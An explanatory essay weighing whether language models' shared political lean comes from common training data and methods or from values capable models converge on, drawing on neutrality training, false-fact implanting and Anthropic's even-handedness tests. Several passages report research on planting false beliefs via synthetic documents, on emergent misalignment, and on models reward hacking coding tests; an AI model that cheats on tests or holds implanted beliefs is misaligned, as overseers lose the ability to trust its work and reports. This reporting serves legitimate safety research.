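# What political neutrality training shows about how deep language models' political agreement runs

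## Political agreement among language models and two explanations of it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots run on such models. Since 2022, researchers have given political questionnaires to dozens of these models, and the answers tend to be left of centre and similar across companies.

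A model's *stance* is the position its answers favour on one contested question, such as gun control. Its *lean* is the overall left or right direction of its stances. A model can lean one way and still take the opposite side on some questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' stances were to the left on the environment and welfare but to the right on law and order.

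Language models may agree politically because companies build them from similar text, by similar methods, with similar people rating the answers. Or perhaps a system that learns enough about the world tends to end up with certain values, whoever builds it. If the first explanation is right, a company that wants a different political lean only has to build its model differently, but if the second is right, it would be working against that tendency.

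### How a chatbot comes by its political answers

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which they feed the model a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The result is a *base model*, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. The text contains many people's opinions about immigration, and the developers decide which sources to include and which documents to filter out, but nobody at this stage tells the model what to conclude.

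*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. Developers then use preference optimisation to train the model on pairs of responses to the same request, one of which a person or another AI system has marked as better. In a common version, they first use these pairs to train a separate *reward model* to score responses, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. Politics can enter at each stage. The example responses may take sides, raters may prefer answers they agree with, and the company may instruct raters in its guidelines on what to prefer.

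After training, the developer can still write a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. An instruction not to volunteer opinions on abortion, for example, changes what users see without changing the model itself.

### What the models agree on

Much of the debate about shared values in language models goes back to *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models a long series of forced choices. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a ten per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The experimenters presented each pair in both orders, to cancel out any effect of order, and counted how often a model chose each outcome.

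From the counts they fitted a *utility* to every outcome: a number such that, of any two outcomes, the chooser picks the one with the higher number. Since models do not choose the same way every time, Mazeika and colleagues treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give a coin toss, and a gap in means as large as the square-root term gives x about 84 per cent of the time. If a model's choices were a jumble, no set of numbers would reproduce them well. The fit improved as models grew. In the largest ones, circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) turned up less than 1 per cent of the time.

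Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's list of 500 utilities with the others' using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. When they ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They call this *utility convergence*.

They also ran the procedure on 150 proposals for US policy, including abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had one language model answer as each of more than 30 politicians and party averages. They then statistically projected all the answers onto two axes. The main axis separated left from right, and most of the language models landed close together, consistent with earlier reports that language models lean left.

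The rise in similarity with capability concerns the 500 general outcomes, most of which, judging by the published examples, have little to do with party politics. On the 150 policy proposals, the finding is that models cluster, not that they grow more similar with capability. Whether the political lean itself grows with capability is less clear. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models sat closer to left-leaning German parties, but Barmettler cites a 2026 comparison by Peng and colleagues in which size did not predict a model's position.

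Barmettler's own data are more recent and cover many more models. They come from Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that candidates fill in so that voters can find a match. Barmettler gave it to 66 models, again as a forced choice, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. All 66 models fell in one narrow region left of the parliamentary centre, and the developer's country made no detectable difference. The leading models of 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3 per cent) than politicians in the same party did (88.6 per cent).

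Barmettler then put 48 real Swiss referenda to the leading models, and the left lean disappeared. The eight models that gave usable answers agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. Their answers also varied more. In German, Grok answered yes on 6 per cent of the ballots and Llama on 65 per cent. Eight models is a small sample, and part of the change may come from replacing a four-point scale with yes or no. Even so, close agreement among models on a questionnaire is weak evidence that they would agree closely on an actual bill.

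A retest of the utility method also gives reason for caution. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same kind of choice during tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Within each model, the broad order of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of contexts, and the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5. Fitted utilities are good at separating outcomes as different as a cured disease and a nuclear war, but they are much less reliable when a model values the outcomes about equally. Many policy disputes involve such close choices, though the retest did not cover party politics.

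Models also agree on matters that no developer set out to teach. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers choose tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. Models tended to choose explaining a concept over making an ethical judgement, and the typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79. On longer professional tasks it fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives explain many of these preferences, since developers reward models for tedious work and the models avoid it anyway. That does not decide between the dull explanation and the interesting one, because models could have picked up the same preferences from shared training text that nobody chose for that purpose.

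### Shared default and convergent value

One explanation is that the agreement is a *shared default*, which arose because the models had similar data, raters or training recipes and would be different if those had been different. For example, rival typewriter makers all used the QWERTY layout, but a different early choice would have given us a different keyboard. The other explanation is that the agreement reflects a *convergent value*, one that capable models tend to arrive at even when their data and developers differ. Calculators from rival makers, for instance, all give fifty-six for seven times eight without the makers having copied one another.

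Mazeika and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, guessing that utility convergence comes from extensive pretraining on overlapping data. But they add that large models also come to represent facts in increasingly similar ways, and that their evaluations may converge in the same way, so the second explanation remains possible. Convergence rises with capability, which fits both explanations, since a stronger model may be closer to an answer that any strong model would reach, or it may have absorbed more of the same text.

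What the agreement is about also matters. *Thin agreement* is agreement on very general values that nearly all human societies endorse. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, for example, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models a standard questionnaire on ten basic human values. The models ranked benevolence, universalism and self-direction near the top and power near the bottom, with little difference between the two countries. Their average ranking correlated at 0.91 with the average of 47 American participants. The participants themselves varied widely, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. The models therefore resemble the human average far more than they resemble a randomly chosen person, which is roughly what one would expect of systems trained on many people's writing.

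*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) casts doubt on even thin agreement. It used a theory from moral psychology that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Models differed from one another and from a representative human sample in which kinds they relied on, and the differences grew with capability. This is the opposite of convergence, and it suggests that findings of agreement depend a good deal on the instrument used.

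*Thick agreement* is agreement on specific questions that divide human societies. If most chatbots favour stricter gun control, that is thick agreement. Thin agreement would not explain it, because something further must lead a model from a general value to a particular stance. Two people can both want fewer needless deaths and still disagree about guns, because they disagree about whether an armed public deters crime or about how to weigh liberty against saved lives.

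Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that ordinary safety training, which aims to make models harmless and honest, must make them lean left if it succeeds. On this account, harmlessness in practice means avoiding harm, exclusion and unfairness, the concerns that progressives weigh most heavily. Developers' guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. Honesty means following the best evidence, and some right-wing positions reject expert consensus on climate or vaccines.

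The "must" is too strong, because Barmettler's models had been through this kind of training and still came out in the centre on real ballots. The half of the argument about harmlessness describes a training method that companies share. Hagendorff allows that a differently conceived alignment might stress community and authority, so the lean that results from harmlessness training is a shared default by the definition above. The half about honesty is more relevant to convergent value, because every serious developer wants accuracy and more capable models are more accurate.

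Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had already tested something close to it. They trained twelve sets of reward models, from base models of three sizes and four collections of true and false statements, and had them score 13,855 matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually widened with model size. The training data contained very little political content, and they removed what they found. They also checked whether quirks of wording could explain the gap, but found little sign of this for three of the four collections and could not identify the cause.

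Hagendorff treats Fulay and colleagues' result as evidence that training for accuracy moves models left because the left accepts scientific consensus. The breakdown by topic fits that explanation poorly. The truthfulness-trained models tilted left most strongly on labour unions, where no scientific consensus settles whose side to take. Their tilt on climate change was no stronger than on a typical topic, and they scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues also tested only reward models, not finished chatbots. Their result is the best lead for the convergent value explanation on contested questions, but it does not identify a mechanism.

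### Where the lean enters

The evidence for a shared default is more direct. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three open model families, chosen because their data do not overlap. Only about 5 per cent of the pretraining documents had a clear political leaning, but left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In the two post-training collections, the ratios were roughly 4.5 and 6.3.

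They then compared the stances of pretraining datasets and models on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and environmental protection. The datasets had very similar stances (an average correlation of 0.96), and the models' stances correlated with those in their own training data (0.88 on average, though the correlation was not statistically significant for one model, Pythia). Most of the models already showed this pattern before post-training.

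This favours a shared default and improves on the guess by Mazeika and colleagues, because developers need not use the same documents to get the same politics if the text they can all gather leans the same way. It also weakens Barmettler's argument that pretraining data cannot be the driver because Chinese and Western models agree, since separate collections can carry the same slant. Whether Chinese and Western models do agree is disputed. Barmettler cites work by Buyl and colleagues, who hold that models reflect the ideology of their creators. However, Ceron and colleagues found only a correlation. All of their collections lean left, so we cannot tell from the comparison what a capable model would do with text that leaned right.

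Post-training adds to the leftward lean. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) put survey statements to 11 models in 30 phrasings. Models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left than base models, although the measurements often shifted with the phrasing. Since companies tend to post-train in similar ways, this too points to a shared default.

An experiment adds causal evidence to the correlations. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on one of two popular instruction datasets, neither designed to teach politics. On immigration, models trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, became markedly more neutral. Models trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, gave more supportive answers. Some of that support may be general agreeableness, since Alpaca's examples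 tend to be supportive across topics. Still, the starting models were identical and the stance depended on the dataset, as we would expect of a shared default. The WildChat result also shows how a default could spread between companies, since a developer who trains on another chatbot's conversations can pick up its reticence as well as its conversational style.

None of this rules out a convergent value. The models in the fine-tuning experiment were small, so they would not show a tendency that appears only in very capable systems. Deliberate changes to models' stances provide another kind of evidence. Developers now train and instruct their chatbots towards political neutrality, and newspapers and academics have tested the results. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a small model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. If a little training of this kind changes a stance,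 does that show the stance was only a shared default, or could a value that capable models tend to reach change just as easily?

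## Whether ease of change can tell a shared default from a convergent value

A natural answer is that a value which any capable model would reach ought to be hard to train away. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the models' political agreement reflected a convergent value, their stances would resist *targeted training* (extra training on examples chosen to change one kind of behaviour) or would return after it.
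2. The models' political stances shift easily under targeted training.
3. So the agreement is a shared default.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A stance could shift easily and then come back, as a convergent value should according to the argument, so anyone who uses the argument has to show that the stances stay shifted. They also have to assume that every stance has the same explanation, although models might have converged on a position about vaccination and merely inherited one about rent control. A more careful version of the argument could fix both problems, but the claim that convergent values resist training has a more serious one.

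Whatever draws models towards a stance acts through training, so once a developer has finished training a model and released it, nothing is left to draw the stance back. That claim may still seem plausible because a value that many different ways of building a model lead to resembles the bottom of a bowl. A marble dropped anywhere in the bowl rolls to the bottom, and it rolls back if you push it up the side, but only because gravity keeps acting on it.

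The calculators and the QWERTY keyboard also suggest that ease of change can't tell a shared default from a convergent value. Calculators all display fifty-six for seven times eight because it is correct, yet an engineer could easily reprogram one to display fifty-four. The QWERTY layout is only a convention, but it has outlasted every attempt to replace it.

How a trait arose and how firmly a model holds it are different properties. A trait's origin concerns a whole population of models, including ones nobody has built, because the question is whether developers using other data and methods would have ended up with the same stance. Firmness is how much more training it takes to change a single finished model. Studying origin requires varying what goes into a model before it has the value. Researchers at Anthropic did something like this when they trained models on material about different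 Model Specs, written descriptions of how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned the models in the same way. The models could come out with different values depending on the spec. Neutrality training starts with a model that already has its stances, so it can directly measure firmness at most.

### False facts as a control case

We can use ordinary facts to test the claim that convergence brings resistance to training, because models have almost certainly converged on them. Any model that learns from enough accurate text will answer that gravity follows an inverse-square law, whoever builds it. If the claim were true, facts like this should be very hard to train away.

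Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to replace such facts with false ones. They wanted to know whether developers could give a model false beliefs for safety purposes, and whether the model would really believe them or only repeat them. A model "believes" a claim here if it behaves, and as far as anyone can tell processes information, as it does with things it learned in the ordinary way.

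They used 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others contradicted events within the data, such as the claim that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in August 2022, when they had rejected it. Still others were subtle technical falsehoods (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air) or egregious ones (gravity follows an inverse-cube law).

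For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote a description of a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. A language model then turned the description into about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. In a method called *synthetic document fine-tuning*, the researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture, usually one claim at a time. The documents for one claim cost between $16 and $80 to generate. They came to about 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions used in pretraining.

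They compared this with two methods that need fewer resources. The first asserted the claim in a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. The second, mechanistic editing, directly rewrites the association between two concepts inside the model.

Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of the resulting beliefs in three ways. The first was *generality*, meaning whether the model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Models trained on the documents or given the system prompts usually used the false claim in tasks like these, while mechanistically edited models mostly did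 not. The documents were all in English, but the models trained on them gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

*Robustness* is whether the belief survives scrutiny and challenge. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage stating the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. System prompts did badly on these tests. In the Kansas case, a model that had only been prompted went back to the correct result after the warning, but the model trained on documents still reported that the amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, changed its answer partway through its reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer.

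A simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the truth did often get the trained models to drop the false claim. But a fake search result supporting the false claim moved the original model about as much, so the effect may only show that models defer to search results.

The third measure was *internal representation*. As a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the sentence is true. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. It mostly classified the false claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except when the claims were the most egregious.

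They then tried a harder test on a smaller model, in which they had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained the probes to detect implanted falsehoods and tested each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the training data and three of the five about events within it. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the synthetic documents have stylistic quirks, such as overusing words that express surprise, and a probe may pick up traces of these.

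A small amount of training often overwrote things the model had learned in pretraining. False answers typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. In tests on several model families, false beliefs took hold at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones, so there is no sign here that more capable models are more resistant. The Kansas vote and Roman concrete examples count against the premise, but the claims about events after the training data don't, since the model had no earlier belief for them to displace.

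The egregious claims were the exception. A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. So some convergent beliefs are hard to change. To find out which ones, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each false claim before training, and this explained about 60 per cent of the variation in success on most of their tests. A fact was hard to replace when the model had assigned the alternative a very low probability.

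This matters for politics because pretraining text contains articulate arguments on both sides of most contested questions. A model that favours stricter gun control has also learned to argue against it, and it probably does not treat the opposing case as it treats an inverse-cube law. If stances behave like facts in this respect, they should be easy to change whatever their origin.

It is far from certain that the method works on values, since Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs and acknowledge that gap. There is some reason to think it does. Anthropic trains Claude partly on synthetic documents that reflect Claude's constitution, the company's published account of how Claude should behave, and reports that this makes misconduct less common in tests unlike the training.

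Training can weaken thin values as well. Betley and colleagues (2025) described *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it harmful or deceptive in unrelated situations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training of this kind raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. If models converge on any value, avoiding needless harm is a likely candidate, yet developers can weaken it without trying to.

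### When a new belief leaves an old association in place

A more recent experiment, in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), gives more support to the idea that convergent values resist training. It involved *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score by cheating, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learn to cheat this way can become misaligned more broadly, apparently because they associate cheating with bad conduct in general. Jose and Stastny wanted to break that association in advance.

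They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model seemed to adopt this belief. In tests mostly adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, it spoke well of reward hacking, applied this view in related tasks and kept to it when challenged. Then they rewarded the model for cheating on coding problems. If the documents had replaced the old association, the cheating should not have spread into wider misconduct, but it spread more than it did without the documents. Runs with the documents ended with combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them.

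Other synthetic documents worked as planned. Jose and Stastny used them to link reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model lacked. Training the model to cheat then also made its ethical answers more consequentialist. They conclude that synthetic documents can add associations more easily than override existing ones. They tested only one model and one kind of further training, and used far less synthetic text than a company might.

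A model could therefore pass every ordinary test of a new political stance while the old one still affected how it responded to later training. This suggests a fourth measure of depth alongside the three from Slocum and colleagues: whether a belief affects the model's response to later training as a genuine belief would.

It does not rescue the argument from premises, though. Jose and Stastny presume that the stubborn association comes from pretraining, where writers often treat cheating as a sign of bad character. A model trained on different text might lack it. Stubbornness is therefore no better than ease of change as a guide to where a value came from, because a shared default can be stubborn if it appears in enough of the training data.

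### How far easy change should move the odds

If both explanations lead us to expect easy change, then observing it tells us little. Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let D be the hypothesis that a stance is a shared default, C the hypothesis that it is a convergent value, and E the observation that it changes easily. Then

P(D | E) / P(C | E) = [P(D) / P(C)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | C)].

The left side is the odds after the observation, and the right side is the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

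Nobody has measured the probabilities needed here, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose a shared default would change easily with probability 0.95 and a convergent value with probability 0.80, since the results on false facts suggest that a convergent value would often change easily too. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. Seeing easy change would raise the probability of a shared default from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent, and from 30 per cent to about 34 per cent.

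The answer depends heavily on the 0.80. A reader who thinks a convergent political value would be more like the law of gravity than like the result of a Kansas referendum might lower it to 0.40, and then even odds become about 70 per cent. Much of the disagreement about what neutrality training shows is disagreement about this number. Defending a low number requires a reason to think the model assigns the opposing stance a very low probability, and it is hard to see what that reason would be on a question that divides human writers.

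With the original numbers, finding that the stance did not change would have been more informative. That result has probability 0.05 under a shared default and 0.20 under a convergent value, so it would lower the probability of a shared default from 50 to 20 per cent. The experiment can therefore be worth running even if we would learn little from its most likely result.

More examples don't help much either. If ten stances all change easily, multiplying the odds by 1.19 ten times raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 85 per cent, but this is valid only if the ten observations are independent. If they all changed because fine-tuning is a powerful tool, the tenth adds almost nothing to the first.

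### Observations that would separate the two explanations better

A better test would look for a result that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other. The most promising candidate is a return of the old stances after further training, because that training would restore the pressure that could cause convergence. Researchers could train a left-leaning model until it leans right, then train it further on mathematics, science and programming, with all political content removed. If capable models tend towards left-leaning stances, the old stances should gradually come back as the model improves, whereas a shared default gives no reason to expect this.

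The earlier finding by Fulay and colleagues, that reward models trained for truthfulness tended to prefer left-leaning statements, suggests a sharper version of the test. Researchers could take a model that targeted training has moved to the right, train it only for factual accuracy, and see whether it drifts left again. But if the further training includes ordinary web text, the model may simply relearn the old slant from the same data, which would look like convergence. An old association can also survive underneath a new belief and resurface later, as the reward hacking experiment shows. Researchers could reduce this problem by starting with a model that had never leaned left. So far, evidence on whether political stances return is limited.

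Comparing left with right is easier, but the result is harder to interpret. If a model has a real tendency towards the left, the same amount of training should move it further left than right. But Ceron and colleagues found that the pretraining text leans left, so a shared default could produce the same asymmetry. A model that is already well to the left also has less room to move that way, which could hide a real tendency. Equal movement in both directions would count somewhat against a convergent value. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports something close to this. Training GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions and answers moved it left or right by matched amounts, even on topics absent from the training.

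Such transfer from trained questions to untrained ones is good evidence that training has changed more than a few memorised answers. If training changes a model's answers on taxation but not on policing, the change is shallow. Transfer is much weaker evidence about whether the model's original views were inherited or convergent. People's opinions on taxation and policing are correlated, and a model that has learned this from text may shift on both at once in either case.

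Evidence from a model's internal states has a similar limit. If only the answers have changed and the old stance remains intact inside the model, the stance has not shifted, which puts the argument's second premise in doubt. If the internal states have changed too, the stance was not firmly held, but that does not show where it came from.

The measurement is also harder for stances than for facts. Researchers can train a probe to detect truth using statements that are plainly true or false, but "the government should restrict handguns" is neither. A useful probe would have to distinguish positions a model favours from positions it is merely describing. Damage from the training can also distort the measurement. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that earlier work found that synthetic document fine-tuning leaves easily readable traces inside a model and harms both its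 capabilities and the coherence of its preferences. A change in a model's internal states may therefore be a side effect of narrow training, unrelated to the stance.

Answers alone are not enough either, especially once developers train on the test. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to treat any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. On simple questions about new claims, it did so 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. At first the model sometimes cited the prompt as its source, so they added a training stage that penalised this.

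The scores mostly improved, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that they also became harder to trust, since the model might simply have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. They therefore checked its internal states for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong". These signs were clear when the original model processed a false claim, but had nearly vanished in the trained model. That is some evidence of a real change, although the belief still gave way under pressure more often than one implanted with its own set of documents. Similarly, once a developer has trained a model to do well on a test of political even-handedness, a good score on that test is poor evidence about what underlies the model's answers.

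The last kind of observation compares how much training it takes to change a political stance with how much it takes to change other traits. The best reply to the objections so far relies on this comparison.

### A comparative version of the argument

A defender of the argument can drop the claim that convergent values resist training and claim only that some things in a model take more training to change than others, even if enough training can change nearly all of them. If contested stances take much less training to change than facts or thin values, they are probably a different kind of thing. On this version, the results on false facts no longer count against the argument and become the baseline for judging how easily stances change.

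This is an improvement. Graham and colleagues needed only 200 examples to shift a model's politics, while Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to replace a fact. That evidence looks favourable, but some of the gap may be due to other differences between the studies. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on conversational examples and went through them four times. They also measured a shift in average lean, whereas Slocum and colleagues were trying to replace one definite answer with another.

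*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* tested both kinds of training and also found that models' politics changed more readily. Fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations changed models' behaviour in a separate task that measured gender bias, although the effect was weaker on questions less closely related to the training. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed what models said on those subjects but not how they behaved in other tasks. However, the two kinds of training differed in both format and content, so either could explain the difference in results. The result for documents also differs from that of Slocum and colleagues, whose false facts did carry over to practical tasks.

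A fair comparison would use the same model and format for every trait and account for the model's starting probabilities. Changes in probability are often measured in *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, going from 50 to 90 per cent takes a shift of about 2.2, while going from 1 to 90 per cent takes about 6.8, roughly three times as much. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount of training needed is proportional to the shift. Then changing a stance on which a model was evenly divided would take about a third as much training as changing its belief in a fact of which it was 99 per cent sure, and this difference would not be evidence of where either came from. Since starting probability explained so much of the success in implanting false facts, researchers should compare each stance with facts about which the model was equally confident.

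Researchers also need to know how much a trait shifts under training that isn't meant to change it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked models' favourite animals during fine-tuning on data with no intended preference, and found that the favourites shifted in no consistent direction. The more probable a preference was at the start, the more it fluctuated. If unrelated training moves a political stance eight points, a ten-point move under targeted training is only slightly more than it would move anyway.

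The effort needed should also be compared for changes of the same depth. It is easy to make a model give a new answer to a familiar question, but it may be much harder to make that answer survive an argument, carry over to new topics and withstand later training. Comparing a shallow change in a stance with a deep change in a factual answer would make the stance seem less firmly held than it is.

Thin values are a particular problem for the comparative version, which works only if they are hard to change. Emergent misalignment suggests that they can be easy to weaken, though the effect is uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varies from question to question and that a model's internal states before the narrow training partly predict where it will appear. Factual beliefs may be hard to change while thin and thick values are both easy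 to change. Ease of change would then separate facts from values, but it would not show which values are convergent.

Most importantly, someone would have to show that how easily a trait can be changed is related to its origin. They could start with traits whose origin we already know. Some stock phrases and formatting habits are shared defaults, which spread as developers trained on one another's output. Correct arithmetic is as clear an example of a convergent trait as any. If the shared defaults were consistently easier to change than the convergent traits, at equal starting confidence and equal depth, then how easily a political stance can be changed would be evidence about where it came from.

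## What developers mean by political neutrality and how they train and test for it

The best-documented attempts to change how chatbots handle politics come from the companies that build them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each described what they want from their models and published results from their own tests, on which newer models generally do better than older ones. These companies have mostly trained their models to behave a certain way when politics comes up. A model can learn to do that without changing its stances, so better test results don't by themselves show that its stances have moved.

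### Training a model to keep its opinions to itself

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives the fullest account of what a developer means by political neutrality. Anthropic wants Claude to analyse opposing views with equal depth and quality, describe each side in terms that side would recognise, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and avoid volunteering political opinions. Claude must still be factually accurate, and should represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus.

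Anthropic pursues political neutrality partly through *character training*, which has included politically relevant traits since early 2024, before the US government began to demand neutrality. The company writes first-person descriptions of traits it wants Claude to have, then applies reinforcement learning. The model produces responses and receives a higher reward for those closer to the traits, which gradually makes similar responses more likely. Nobody has to specify a correct position on abortion or gun control, because the reward depends on how well the response fits the description.

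Several of the published traits concern what Claude should say. Under one, Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Under another, Claude should give information or discuss perspectives on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration without taking sides. This trait begins by describing Claude as generally happy to offer opinions, but on these subjects it reads, "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion".

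By training for traits like these, developers teach a model a *neutrality norm*, a rule about when to voice or withhold political positions, which is separate from the positions it holds. Similarly, a judge who never discusses elections at work may still vote, and colleagues can't tell from that silence which party the judge prefers.

Other traits bear more directly on political content. One is acknowledging the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints, which could change what Claude says about marriage or schooling. Another is avoiding strong partisan stances on issues Claude believes are complex and open to reasonable disagreement, so Claude has to judge which issues qualify. A model that considered the case for a carbon tax settled could argue for the tax without breaking this rule, so a model's political views can still affect its answers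 through its judgment of which issues are contested.

Reinforcement learning rewards the text of a response, and a model can produce balanced text in more than one way. Training might teach Claude to withhold a preference for stricter gun laws, or it might weaken the preference until it disappeared. Both would receive the same reward. Withholding seems like the smaller change, since the model has already seen neutral writing in encyclopaedias and news reports. But this is a guess, and checking it requires tests that can detect a preference behind neutral writing.

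Anthropic also uses the system prompt on Claude.ai, its consumer site, to tell Claude to behave this way. The company reports that the wording can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof. Businesses that use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API) need not follow the same standards and can configure Claude to reflect their own perspectives. The arrangement was much the same in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes post-training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, and the Claude.ai system prompt still has separate wording on even-handedness.

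OpenAI has a similar ideal. According to its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. This commitment comes from the "Seeking the Truth Together" principle in OpenAI's Model Spec. Objectivity is only the default, so OpenAI does not count a one-sided explanation as biased if the user asked for one. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

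Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced the Llama 4 models, sets the more ambitious goal of removing bias from the company's models altogether. It acknowledges that leading language models have historically leaned left on debated topics and blames the training data available on the internet. Meta knows what it trained on, but it offers no evidence for this shared-default explanation. The improvements it describes are mainly in conduct. Llama should answer more questions, explain both sides of an issue and respond to different viewpoints without passing judgement.

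### The Paired Prompts test

Anthropic measures even-handedness by sending a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The test combines nine common types of task with 150 political topics to make 1,350 pairs of requests, according to its technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. The tasks include writing persuasive essays, stories and jokes, evaluating evidence, and saying whether the model would support a policy.

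The model answers each request once, with no follow-up. Another model then grades the answers on three criteria. *Even-handedness* means that both requests receive help of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair scores badly. *Opposing perspectives* measures whether a response acknowledges the other side, for instance through caveats. *Refusals* counts the requests the model declines.

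For the main results, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models under test, as the grader. Anthropic took the grades from the probabilities the grader assigned to the next token, rather than from a written judgement.

| Model | System prompt during the test | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
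| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% | 35% | 3% |
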